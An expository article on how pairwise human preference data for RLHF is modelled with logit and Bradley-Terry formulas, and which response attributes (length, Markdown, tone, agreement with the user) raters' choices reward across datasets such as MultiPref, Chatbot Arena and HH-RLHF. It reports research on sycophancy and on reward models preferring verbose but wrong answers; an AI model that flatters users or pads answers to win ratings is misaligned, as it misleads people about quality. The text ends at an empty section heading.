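# Which Attributes of Model Responses Human Raters Attend To

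## How pairwise choices are turned into weights on attributes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers therefore show people two responses to the same prompt and have them pick the better one. These raters, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users, tend to pick the longer, better formatted and more confident response.

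Why raters do so is less clear. They may weigh everything they read and like such answers. They may also ignore some properties of a response, decide on one property before considering any other, or use shortcuts when the comparison is hard. Each explanation is a claim about how much weight raters give to attributes, which are any properties on which two responses can differ, such as length, tone or accuracy. Analysts don't observe these weights but estimate them from raters' choices, using a model that psychologists and economists developed long before chatbots.

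### The rating task

Each record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two responses, an instruction, a rater and a choice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) gives a typical example. The instruction is to determine which response is more helpful, and the prompt asks for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other says that people have put mayonnaise and mustard in beef patties, and that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The rater chose the second response, but the reason can't be inferred from the choice alone.

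The public dataset MultiPref has 10,461 pairwise comparisons. Four raters from a pool of 227 judged each one, two of them crowdworkers and two with a graduate degree in the relevant field. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, and about 26% of the overall judgements were ties.

Developers use these records mainly to train a reward model, which predicts which response raters would choose. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer technique, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and fits the language model to the choices directly. Arena-style leaderboards use the same sort of comparison to rank whole models. In training, the language model learns to produce more of whatever attributes win comparisons. For example, when Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi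 (2026), in *BA-DPO*, applied direct preference optimization to a small model using MultiPref's choices, its answers grew by about 96 tokens (word fragments).

### From utility to probability

The random utility model starts from the idea that a rater gets some amount of satisfaction, or utility, from each response and picks the one with more. For response A,

$$U_A = \beta_1 x_{A1} + \beta_2 x_{A2} + \dots + \beta_K x_{AK} + \varepsilon_A = V_A + \varepsilon_A .$$

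Here $x_{Ak}$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in response A, and $\beta_k$ is the weight on that attribute. The noise term $\varepsilon_A$ covers everything else that affects the choice, such as unmeasured attributes, the rater's mood, or a misclick. The rater chooses A over B when $U_A > U_B$, which means $\varepsilon_B < \varepsilon_A + d$, where $d = V_A - V_B$.

To get a probability out of this, the analyst has to assume some distribution for the noise. The usual choice, which Tomlinson and Benson set out in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), is the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Its attraction is that the algebra comes out cleanly. Suppose $\varepsilon_A$ equals $t$. Then A wins with probability $\exp(-e^{-(t+d)})$. Averaging over all values of $t$, with the Gumbel density $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$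 and the substitution $u = e^{-t}$, gives

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \int_0^\infty e^{-u(1+e^{-d})}\,du = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} .$$

This is the logit formula. Solving it for $d$ shows what a weight is:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_1(x_{A1}-x_{B1}) + \dots + \beta_K(x_{AK}-x_{BK}) .$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, and $\beta_k$ is how much the log-odds increase when the difference in attribute $k$ grows by one unit.

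The Bradley-Terry model, standard in RLHF, uses the same formula but replaces the weighted sum with a single score $r$ for each response, so that $d = r_A - r_B$. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, calls the version with free scores "unstructured" and the version with attributes "structured". She applies both to the choices of 303 students in Vienna, who compared six foreign universities in pairs and chose where they would rather spend a semester. (She assumes normal rather than Gumbel noise, which changes the curve slightly but not the logic.) The scores from the unstructured model are enough to rank the universities, with London at the top and Stockholm at the bottom. Explaining why students chose as they did requires the weights from the structured model, which are −0.84 for being in a Latin country and positive for teaching in a language that the student knows.

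Liu and colleagues explain that in a reward model, a neural network converts the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 for LLaMA 7B), and the score can be a weighted sum of that list. If the list is held fixed, fitting the score is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' numbers. But the numbers aren't labeled with attributes, so anyone who wants to know the weight on length or confidence has to measure that attribute separately and include it in a regression.

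The formula uses only the differences between the two responses, so choices don't measure absolute quality. A rater who finds both responses terrible can make the same choices as one who finds both excellent.

### Length as a worked example

Ferrara and colleagues called a response in MultiPref "long" if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner. Leaving ties aside, 59% of judgements concerned a pair with one long response, and raters chose the long response in 73% of those judgements. The odds of choosing it were therefore 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. When a regression contains only one yes-or-no attribute, the attribute's weight is the natural logarithm of these odds, which here is 0.99. The formula $1/(1+e^{-0.99})$ converts the weight back to 0.73, the proportion of judgements in which raters chose the long response.

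The formula adds the weights of different attributes. Suppose, for illustration, that accuracy had a weight of 2. A long, inaccurate response would then have log-odds of 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 against a short, accurate one, and would win about 27 times in 100. Choice researchers call this a compensatory rule because enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another. The formula assumes this rule, so an analyst who fits the formula to raters' choices will get a set of weights even if the raters decided in some other way.

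Units matter when comparing weights across studies. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), for example, measures length in characters and expresses the difference between two responses in standard deviations. A weight of 0.99 on that measure would mean something different from a weight of 0.99 on "at least 1.5 times as long".

The estimated weights also depend on how consistently raters choose. Let $\alpha$ be the scale, a number that is large when raters choose consistently and small when they choose erratically. The log-odds are then $\alpha$ times the weighted sum, so every weight in the regression output is a product, $\alpha\beta_k$. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, stress that choices identify only this product. If the MultiPref raters had valued length just as much but had been half as consistent,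 the estimated weight would have been about 0.5 and the longer response would have won 62 times in 100. An analyst comparing the two groups might well conclude, wrongly, that the second cared less about length.

Ratios of weights don't have this problem, because $\alpha$ multiplies every weight and cancels. If the weight on length is half the weight on accuracy, it stays half no matter how erratic the raters are.

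### How a preference dataset differs from a choice experiment

Economists mostly apply this model to surveys designed for it, called choice experiments. *A step-by-step guide to design, implement, and analyze a discrete choice experiment* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2020) uses a hypothetical medicine as an example. The respondent sees a table with a column for each option and rows for efficacy, side effects, dose, administration and price. One option is 100% effective, causes nausea in one patient in 10,000, and comes as a weekly injection at €150 a month. Another is 80% effective, has no side effects, and comes as a daily pill at €200. The respondent picks one option or neither, then moves on to the next table.

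Those five attributes have two or three possible levels each, which makes 108 possible medicines and 5,778 possible pairs. No survey can ask about all of them, so the researcher selects a set of pairs in which the attributes vary independently enough to estimate each weight precisely. Pérez-Troncoso reports that 70% of choice experiments use between three and seven attributes, which keeps the tables short. *Stated Choice Methods in Long-Acting and Extended-Release HIV Technologies*, a review of 50 studies, found a median of five, with 12 choices per respondent.

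A preference dataset has the same mathematical form but almost none of this design, because its attributes occur in whatever combinations the models happened to produce. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, another public dataset, in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source because political positions change. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also longer, more cautious and written in full sentences. An experimenter would have added a short correct answer and a long, cautious, wrong one to separate correctness from length and caution.

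Attributes can be almost perfectly correlated. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one in 99.3% of cases, and human raters picked the better one 66.9% of the time. Regression could not separate the effects of length and quality on those choices, so the researchers brought raters back to judge new versions of the pairs in which the weaker output was longer. This was a small choice experiment, though an imperfect one, since rewriting a text to reach a word count may change more than its length.

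More data or better-chosen pairs can reduce the problem of tight bundles, but they do not remove another difference between the medicine table and a model response. The table lists side effects in a labelled row, but nothing in a response marks a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph as an error. To take the error into account, the rater must read that far, notice the number and know that it is wrong. The analyst's $x_k$ is the attribute as the analyst measured it, and the rater may have had something quite different in mind or not considered the attribute at all.

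### What a weight near zero can mean

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winners of pairwise comparisons between clinical answers were systematically longer than the losers, but no better on safety-critical criteria. A regression on such choices would give length a clear positive weight and safety a weight of zero or less. That would not necessarily mean that raters don't care about safety, because a rater who fails to penalise a wrong dose may not have noticed it.

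The rater may never have read the fourth paragraph. Economists use the term attribute non-attendance for choosing as if an attribute were absent. Or the rater may have read it, recognised the mistake and thought it unimportant for the question, which is indifference, a true $\beta_k$ of zero. The rater may also have read the sentence and cared a good deal about doses but not known the right one, which is a failure to detect the error. Finally, the rater may have recognised the error and minded it, but chosen erratically out of fatigue or haste, so that noise obscured the preference.

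As rough bookkeeping, the estimated weight on an attribute is a product of four factors:

$$w_k \approx \alpha \cdot a_k \cdot q_k \cdot \beta_k ,$$

where $a_k$ is the share of comparisons in which the rater looks at the attribute, $q_k$ runs from 0 for a rater who can only guess at the difference to 1 for one who always sees it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_k$ are scale and value as before. (The relation is approximate because a mixture of looking and not looking does not follow a logit curve exactly.) If any factor is near zero, so is the weight. The difficulty that Hess and Rose describe for scale and value thus extends to attention and detection: the choices reveal the product, and the factors have to come from somewhere else.

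Noise is the easiest of the four to recognise because it shrinks every weight together, so a rater with a substantial weight on length and none on accuracy is not just choosing at random. Failure to detect can be the most misleading. A rater who values accuracy highly, cannot check it, and takes a confident tone as a sign of it will show no weight on accuracy and a large one on confidence. These weights look the same as those of a rater who enjoys confident prose and does not care whether it is true.

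Most estimates pool the choices of many raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the resulting score depends on who took part and on how the model combines them, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Raters with strong and opposite tastes can cancel out, and a pooled weight near zero may therefore not describe any single rater. Ferrara and colleagues simulated three groups of raters with average weights of 2.5, 1.0 and −0.5 on one attribute, and groups that roughly agreed, at around 1.0, on another. On pairs that differed in nothing else, the pooled weight was 0.70 for the disputed attribute and 0.95 for the other, although the average taste for the disputed one was, if anything, slightly stronger.

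Researchers can also ask people which attributes they ignored. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) did this in *Attending to the Reasons for Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, and also asked why. Some respondents had ignored an attribute because it made no difference to them, so their non-attendance reflected indifference. Others said they had ignored an attribute to simplify the choice, but their choices showed that they had not ignored it completely.

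## What raters' choices favour in the main preference datasets

In most large preference datasets, longer and more structured responses win more often, though the size of this advantage varies a good deal. Many other attributes help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Nearly all the estimates come from existing votes, so they describe which attributes correlate with winning.

### Length and formatting

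On the website Chatbot Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score per language model, and publish the scores as a leaderboard. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, wanted to know how much of a model's score came from its style. They added four style features to the regression, a technique that they call style control. For a vote between model $a$, which wrote response A, and model $b$, which wrote response B,

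$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = s_a - s_b + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \beta_3 z_3 + \beta_4 z_4 .$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the models' scores. The $z$ terms are the differences between the two responses in length, counted in tokens, and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. (Models produce these with Markdown, a simple markup that the site displays as formatting.)

Length enters as the difference between the two responses' token counts divided by their sum. Comparing responses of 520 and 500 tokens gives 0.02, while comparing responses of 40 and 20 tokens gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. If an unusually capable model writes long answers, its capability counts toward its own score $s$. The weight on length depends mostly on whether models do better than usual when their answers are longer than usual.

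Length had by far the largest weight, and the formatting features had only secondary effects. When the regression included style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the tone of the response to the regression. They used a language model to sort tone into five classes. They also ran the regression with only these two attributes.

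| Attribute | Weight, all features | Weight, emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | |
| Headers | 0.029 | |
| Lists | 0.020 | |
| Bold | 0.014 | |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 | 0.001 |

The weight on length, 0.238, is about eight times the weight on headers. Its effect on a single vote depends on the unit, which Chen and colleagues do not restate. If the feature is the plain proportion, a response twice as long as the other gains 0.238 × 1/3 = 0.08 in log-odds and wins 52 times in 100. If they also divided the proportion by its standard deviation, a response longer by one standard deviation wins 56 times in 100. The second reading seems more likely, because under the first, length would hardly affect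 votes enough to reorder a leaderboard. Either way, 0.238 is not comparable with the weight of 0.99 on length in MultiPref, which is for a yes-or-no attribute.

As the two columns for tone show, leaving length and formatting out of the regression raises the weight on a very positive tone by half and nearly doubles the penalty on a neutral tone. Cheerful responses evidently tend to be longer or more formatted, so the smaller regression attributes some of the effect of length and formatting to tone. Any weight in the larger regression could be distorted in the same way if the regression omits something correlated with that attribute.

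Very positive responses beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, which Chen and colleagues attribute to prompts such as "Roast me", where the user is asking for insults. A single weight on tone averages over prompts that call for different tones.

In MultiPref, long responses won by odds of about 2.7 to 1, and Ferrara and colleagues found almost exactly the same odds for responses with Markdown (a weight of 0.98). The Markdown estimate rests on fewer judgements, because only 26% of them compared a response containing Markdown with one that did not, while the equivalent figure for length was 59%.

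The weight on length hardly depends on the cut-off Ferrara and colleagues used to count a response as longer. It was 0.91 for responses at least 1.25 times as long as the other response, 1.04 for at least twice as long, and 1.05 for at least three times as long. So even responses at least three times as long won only about 74% of the time, against 73% for the original cut-off of 1.5. If raters valued every extra word equally, the weight would have kept growing. Perhaps raters notice that one response is longer but not by how much, or perhaps very long responses have faults that cancel out the extra content.

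Ferrara and colleagues counted wins for length and for Markdown separately, without adjusting either for the other or for quality. Long responses probably contain Markdown more often than short ones. If so, many of the same votes support both estimates, and adding the two weights would count one advantage twice. There is some evidence that quality inflates the estimate for length. Ferrara and colleagues also estimated the length term while training a language model on the same votes, so that the content of the responses could account for some of the wins. The term settled between 0.69 and 0.81, which corresponds to odds of 2.0 to 2.2 to 1, lower than before but still considerable.

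Length and Markdown had equal weights in the votes, but training did not change them equally. Under ordinary training, the small model's answers grew by 96 tokens, while the share that used Markdown rose from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs.

### Attributes that nobody specified in advance

These regressions can only find attributes that a researcher thought to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for extracting attributes from the responses themselves and applies it to seven datasets.

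The method first uses an embedding model to turn each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other describes how the two responses differ, but in numbers that a person can't interpret. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that compresses the difference into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. Their autoencoder has 32 features but can use only four for an average pair, and it sets the rest to zero. This restriction pushes each feature toward one recognisable kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of that attribute and negative if response B does.

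A language model then reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the responses. A second model applies this description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the second model's labels correlate with the feature's values. Up to this point, the method does not use the raters' choices.

The choices come in at the last step, a separate logistic regression for each feature:

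$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = c + \beta_k z_k + \gamma \ell ,$$

where $z_k$ is the value of the feature, $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $c$ is a constant. Including $\ell$ holds length constant, so the feature gets no credit merely for occurring in longer responses.

Movva and colleagues express their results as changes in win rate. Each change is the predicted chance that response A wins when it has more of a feature, minus the chance that it wins when response B has more. For Markdown formatting in Chatbot Arena, the change is +19 percentage points, so the more formatted response wins about 60 times in 100 against a rival of the same length. For refusing the user's request, it is −31 points, so a refusal wins only about 35 times in 100. The MultiPref estimate for Markdown would be about +45 points on this measure, but it does not hold length constant.

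The table gives the most and least favoured feature in each dataset, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | Most favoured | Least favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | Markdown formatting, +19 | Refusing the request, −31 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited raters | Direct, practical suggestions, +36 | Prose instead of lists, −48 |
| PRISM | Recruited raters | Informative answer of several sentences, +44 | Answering only "yes", −32 |
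| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | Clean language, +14; no harmful advice, +14 | Deflecting or sounding unsure, −14; going along with violent or illegal requests, −14 |
| Reddit | Forum users, by upvoting | Concise, direct advice, +31 | Brief reply without substance, −12 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Recruited raters | Essay-style answer, +10 | Fulfilling a harmful request, −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Mostly a language model | Fluent, coherent language, +43 | Short, minimal response, −34 |

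Preferences for direct, on-topic answers and for structured formatting over plain paragraphs recur across the datasets. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset, and some conflict. To compare datasets on the same attributes, Movva and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each of the first five. Flippant jokes made raters more likely to choose a response on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage in Chatbot Arena but the largest disadvantage in PRISM.

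The datasets conflict most sharply on safety. The refusals that lose badly in Chatbot Arena are often refusals of sexual or otherwise toxic requests, and the winning response often complied. In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, raters are less likely to choose a response that complies with a harmful request.

The feature descriptions may be misleading. On Reddit, the two most favoured features are "concise, direct advice" at +31 and a "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" at +29. Because word count is held constant, neither can be a simple preference about length, and one has to read the comments to find out what the features measure.

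The +19 for Markdown also seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that formatting mattered little compared with length on the same website. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two regressions control for different things. Li and colleagues give every model its own score. Movva and colleagues do not, so if better models use more Markdown, some of the +19 is due to those models' other strengths. Li and colleagues also count headers, lists and bold passages separately. Because these tend to occur together, the effect of formatting is split across three smaller weights.

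Movva and colleagues limited the autoencoder to four active features per pair, out of 32 in total, because larger numbers gave redundant features that were harder to interpret. They used the same setting for all seven datasets and suggest a higher one where responses are very long. The four active features therefore don't show that raters weigh about four attributes. The autoencoder learns from the responses alone, so its features would be the same whichever responses raters chose.

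Accuracy is absent from the table for a similar reason. In the conference version of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) say they removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers. Correctness might dominate the choices on such questions, and text embeddings are unlikely to encode it. The method therefore doesn't test whether raters care about accuracy.

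Movva and colleagues tested how much of raters' behaviour the 32 features capture by comparing them with a reward model trained on the same choices. They scored both by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Averaged over datasets, the features scored 0.67 and the reward model 0.77, so the features achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They achieved 93% of it in Chatbot Arena but only 30% in HH-RLHF, where most of what is predictable about raters' choices must depend on something the features miss.

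Some raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60% of 5,000 explanations mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features. For example, one rater preferred a cycling itinerary because the list format made the route easier to read. These explanations are better evidence of attention than a regression weight because the rater names the attribute. But a third of them match by chance, and people do not always accurately report the reasons for their choices.

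Community Alignment identifies its raters, so researchers can measure how much they differ. Plain paragraphs were the least popular feature overall and the most divisive. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs to lists, so the strongly negative average weight has the wrong sign for them. Economists call such real differences in what people value "taste heterogeneity".

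### Agreement, truth and length in HH-RLHF

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from 2022, is among the oldest of these datasets, and researchers have examined it repeatedly. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs from the dataset's helpfulness subset. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on about two dozen features, including truthfulness, politeness, assertiveness and humour. They coded each feature as +1, 0 or −1 and estimated all the weights together in a logistic regression, with a prior that pulled the weights toward zero.

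Agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters preferred, though an authoritative, assertive manner was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. Raters also tended to favour truthful responses, so they did not simply reward flattery.

No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 points, from 50% to 56%. Movva and colleagues' measure would double this to 12 points, because it compares the chance of winning when a response has the feature with the chance when its rival has it. Their largest effects in HH-RLHF are 14 points, so the largest effects in the two analyses are fairly similar in size, despite different features and different subsets of the data.

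Together, Sharma and colleagues' features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. This is much better than the sparse features did on HH-RLHF, probably because GPT-4 answered questions that already call for a judgement of quality, such as "Which response is better written?" and "Which is more relevant?" GPT-4 compared the two responses on each question, and its answers can predict a rater's choice even if the rater only skimmed the responses.

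The features included conciseness but not length. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, measured length directly across all of HH-RLHF, not only the helpfulness part. Winning responses were on average 2.87 words, or 16 characters, longer. This difference is small next to the MultiPref result, but the two numbers measure different things. Oprea and Bâra compared average lengths, and in most of their pairs the two responses were nearly equally long. Raters who always chose the longer of two such responses would still produce a small average difference. The full dataset also combines helpfulness and harmlessness data, so a preference for longer answers in one part could offset a preference for short refusals in the other.

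Oprea and Bâra found that tone was just as weakly correlated with winning. The correlation was 0.017 for positive sentiment and −0.007 for markers of politeness. Yet when they gave their best reward model the length of each response as an explicit input, its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.77. An attribute with almost no effect on average can still help predict choices if its effect depends on what else is in the response.

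### Why the weights differ between datasets

The weight of an attribute in raters' choices depends on the prompts, the raters, their instructions and how developers produced the responses. These usually change together from one dataset to the next, so it is hard to tell which one causes a difference in weight.

PRISM and Community Alignment allow a fairly clean comparison, because raters in both were told to start conversations about values with a language model. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and vary in style, tone and whether the model answers at all, so raters could often penalise refusals and one-word replies. For Community Alignment, the developers told a single model to write four answers expressing diverse values. These responses are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, such as how much they say about the environment or social justice. If the responses in a dataset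 never differ on an attribute, nobody can estimate its weight, however much raters care about it.

The Reddit data differ in a more basic way, because voters weren't asked to compare two responses. Movva and colleagues counted a comment as the winner if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other comment. Some people who upvoted the winning comment may never have read the other one.

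*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters, is the most informative case for the effects of instructions and rater pools. One vendor recruited raters for general, scientific and coding prompts in English, and another recruited raters for prompts in 13 other languages. Wang, Zeng and colleagues then trained one reward model on the English choices and one on the multilingual choices, starting from the same Llama model.

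They tested both reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct response with one containing a planted error. When both responses were concise, each model scored the correct one higher in about 85% of pairs. When only the wrong response was verbose, the English model's accuracy fell by 25 points to 60%, and the multilingual model's by 6 points to 78%. Markdown had a smaller effect. When both responses were verbose, adding it to the wrong one lowered the English model's accuracy by 7.5 points and the multilingual model's by 4.

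Verbosity favoured the wrong answer under both reward models, but about four times as strongly under the one trained on the English choices. Differences in the prompts or in how raters used the scale could explain this gap, so it does not show that English speakers care more about length. The multilingual prompts came from an older collection and may have been easier. The English raters tended to call one response "better", while the multilingual raters more often chose "slightly better", which Wang and colleagues think may reflect how the vendors trained them.

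The coding data show the effect of instructions more clearly. Wang and colleagues told the coding raters to consider whether the code was correct, had enough comments and followed an established style. A reward model trained only on these raters' choices picked the correct response in 94% of RM-Bench pairs when that response was also the longer or more formatted one. When the wrong response was longer or more formatted, the model picked the correct one in 52% of pairs, which is close to chance. The raters had followed their instructions to favour well-presented code, and the model trained on their choices learned to favour presentation in general.

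### Why a weight is not yet evidence of attention

A positive weight means that preferred responses have more of an attribute than rejected ones, other measured attributes being equal. Raters may not have looked at the attribute itself. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which is longer and often better. A rater who attends only to the reasoning will still produce a positive weight on length.

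In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, apparently because responses that mentioned it wandered off the question. One user asks for an elegant outfit for a formal event, and a response opens by saying that sustainability should be at the forefront of fashion choices. Another user wants to build a first website and is told about the environmental impact of having one. The regression had no measure of relevance, so a penalty for wandering off the question would have shown up as an effect of sustainability. Hostility to environmental concerns is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

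Better controls would help with a case like that one. They cannot settle whether a shared preference for length is a bias or a sound judgement, as Ferrara and colleagues prove. Suppose that a long response has true value $r_A$, a short one has true value $r_B$, and every rater gives long responses an undeserved bonus $\theta$. The log-odds of choosing the long response are then

$$r_A - r_B + \theta .$$

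Raising the true value of every long response by some amount and lowering $\theta$ by the same amount leaves the log-odds unchanged, and so the probability of every vote. The votes therefore determine the total advantage of long responses, but not how much of it is value and how much is bias. They do show differences between raters, because raters with different bonuses will vote differently on the same pairs.

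Raters' choices also don't by themselves show how closely they read. One rater may read two responses to the end and prefer the longer because it answers more of the question, while another glances at both and picks the one that looks more thorough. If they choose the same responses, their estimated weights on length will be identical. Only experiments that alter one attribute at a time, or records of what raters read, could distinguish them.

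## The view that raters weigh everything and like longer, structured answers

The simplest explanation is that raters do follow the compensatory rule, weighing everything they find in both responses and picking the longer or better formatted one because it is usually better. A long answer has room for exceptions, examples and intermediate steps, and a list lets readers find the step they need. *JudgmentBench* points out that quality in legal work often consists of handling edge cases, nuanced reasoning and attention to detail, all of which can take more words.

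There is some evidence that extra text helps people in some situations. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people judged whether a question-answering system had answered correctly. Longer explanations made them better at this than concise ones when they read the explanations, but worse when they listened to them, perhaps because a reader can skim and go back. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision if they were dining with friends, but not if they were dining alone. In a follow-up, the benefit appeared only when people knew little about their companion.

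If raters prefer longer responses because they contain more useful content, length should help less once extra words stop adding anything. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found roughly this pattern in reward models trained on HH-RLHF. Scores rose steadily with length among short responses, flattened among longer ones, and in some cases fell slightly for the longest.

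### Length as a stand-in for content

On this view, much of the apparent effect of length in the preference datasets is due to content, which the regressions did not measure. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

Suppose that raters care only about whether a response covers an important point that the other one misses, and that covering it adds 2 to the log-odds of winning. They give length no weight at all. Out of 100 pairs, the longer response is more complete in 60, the shorter is more complete in 10, and the two are equally complete in 30. A more complete response wins 88% of the time, so the longer response wins about

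$$60 \times 0.88 + 30 \times 0.50 + 10 \times 0.12 = 69$$

of the 100 comparisons. An analyst who records only length will estimate its weight as the logarithm of 69/31, or 0.80, which is not far below the 0.99 in MultiPref. As a rule of thumb,

$$\text{estimated weight on length} \approx \beta_L + \beta_C\,\delta ,$$

where $\beta_L$ and $\beta_C$ are the true weights on length and completeness, and $\delta$ is how much more complete the longer response is on average. Here $\delta$ is (60 − 10)/100 = 0.5, which gives 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. (The rule is exact for straight-line relations and only approximate for the logit curve.)

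If the analyst also records completeness accurately, the weight on length falls to zero. Suppose the analyst notices only half of the differences in completeness. The analyst then records 65 pairs as equally complete, and the longer response still wins about 65% of those, so the analysis still assigns length much of the weight that belongs to completeness.

Votes on the French site compar:IA show how large such effects can be. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 comparisons between 116 models. The estimated advantage of lists was 16.8% when lists were the only formatting feature in the regression, but fell to 6.6% when the researchers added headers, bold, emojis and code blocks. The estimate for headers also fell by about 60%. Content is harder to count than formatting. Even a human label for length may not separate length from content, because the HelpSteer3 guidelines, which Wang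 and colleagues reproduce, tell raters to call a response verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail".

### Pairs that differ in one attribute

Experimenters can hold content constant instead of measuring it. They change one attribute of a response, leave everything else alone, and ask people to choose between the two versions. In the example above, a padded response would win against the original half the time if raters were indifferent to length, more often if they liked length for its own sake, and less often if padding annoyed them.

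*Judging the Judges* (2026) tests language models as judges on two kinds of response pairs. In some pairs, the longer response elaborates on the shorter one without adding facts. In others, the shorter response leaves out some of the longer one's content. A judge that responds only to length would pick the longer response in both cases. A judge that responds only to content would pick the longer response when the shorter one is missing content, and would otherwise have no preference or slightly favour the shorter one. Three of the models favoured the longer response in both kinds of pairs, so they seem to have responded to both content and length.

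The main study of this kind with human raters is by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They altered five attributes:

- **Length:** the same answer in more words.
- **Structure:** a list or similar layout in place of prose.
- **Jargon:** technical terms in place of everyday ones.
- **Sycophancy:** agreement with the user's opinion and praise for it.
- **Vagueness:** many general statements in place of a few specific ones.

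They used 100 questions for each attribute. For length, structure and jargon, these were single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one about whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing.

GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to increase the attribute. Rewriting can introduce accidental changes, such as a smoother style, and raters might respond to those. So GPT-4o rewrote the altered answer again to reduce the attribute, and raters compared the two rewrites. Accidental changes should be present in both, since both were rewritten.

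Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. For four of the attributes, the researchers recruited fluent English speakers in the United States and Britain through Prolific. These raters had passed a test for AI rating work and had to justify each choice in writing. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because that required expertise. The table compares people with the average of four reward models.

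| Attribute | People chose the altered response | Reward models scored it higher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |

For these pairs, the view that raters like longer, structured answers is right about structure but not about length. People strongly favoured structure even when the content was meant to stay the same, which fits the idea that a list is easier to use. But of the 100 length pairs, 89 had a clear majority, and the longer version won only 30 of those (33.7%). With so few pairs the exact rate is uncertain, though a true rate above 50% would be hard to reconcile with this result.

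The pairs did not perfectly isolate the attribute being tested. In the published example for length, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol, but in much stiffer prose, so raters who rejected it may have been rejecting the style. Short questions may also call for short answers, and having to justify a choice may make people read more carefully than usual.

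### Whether raters are to blame for a model's bias

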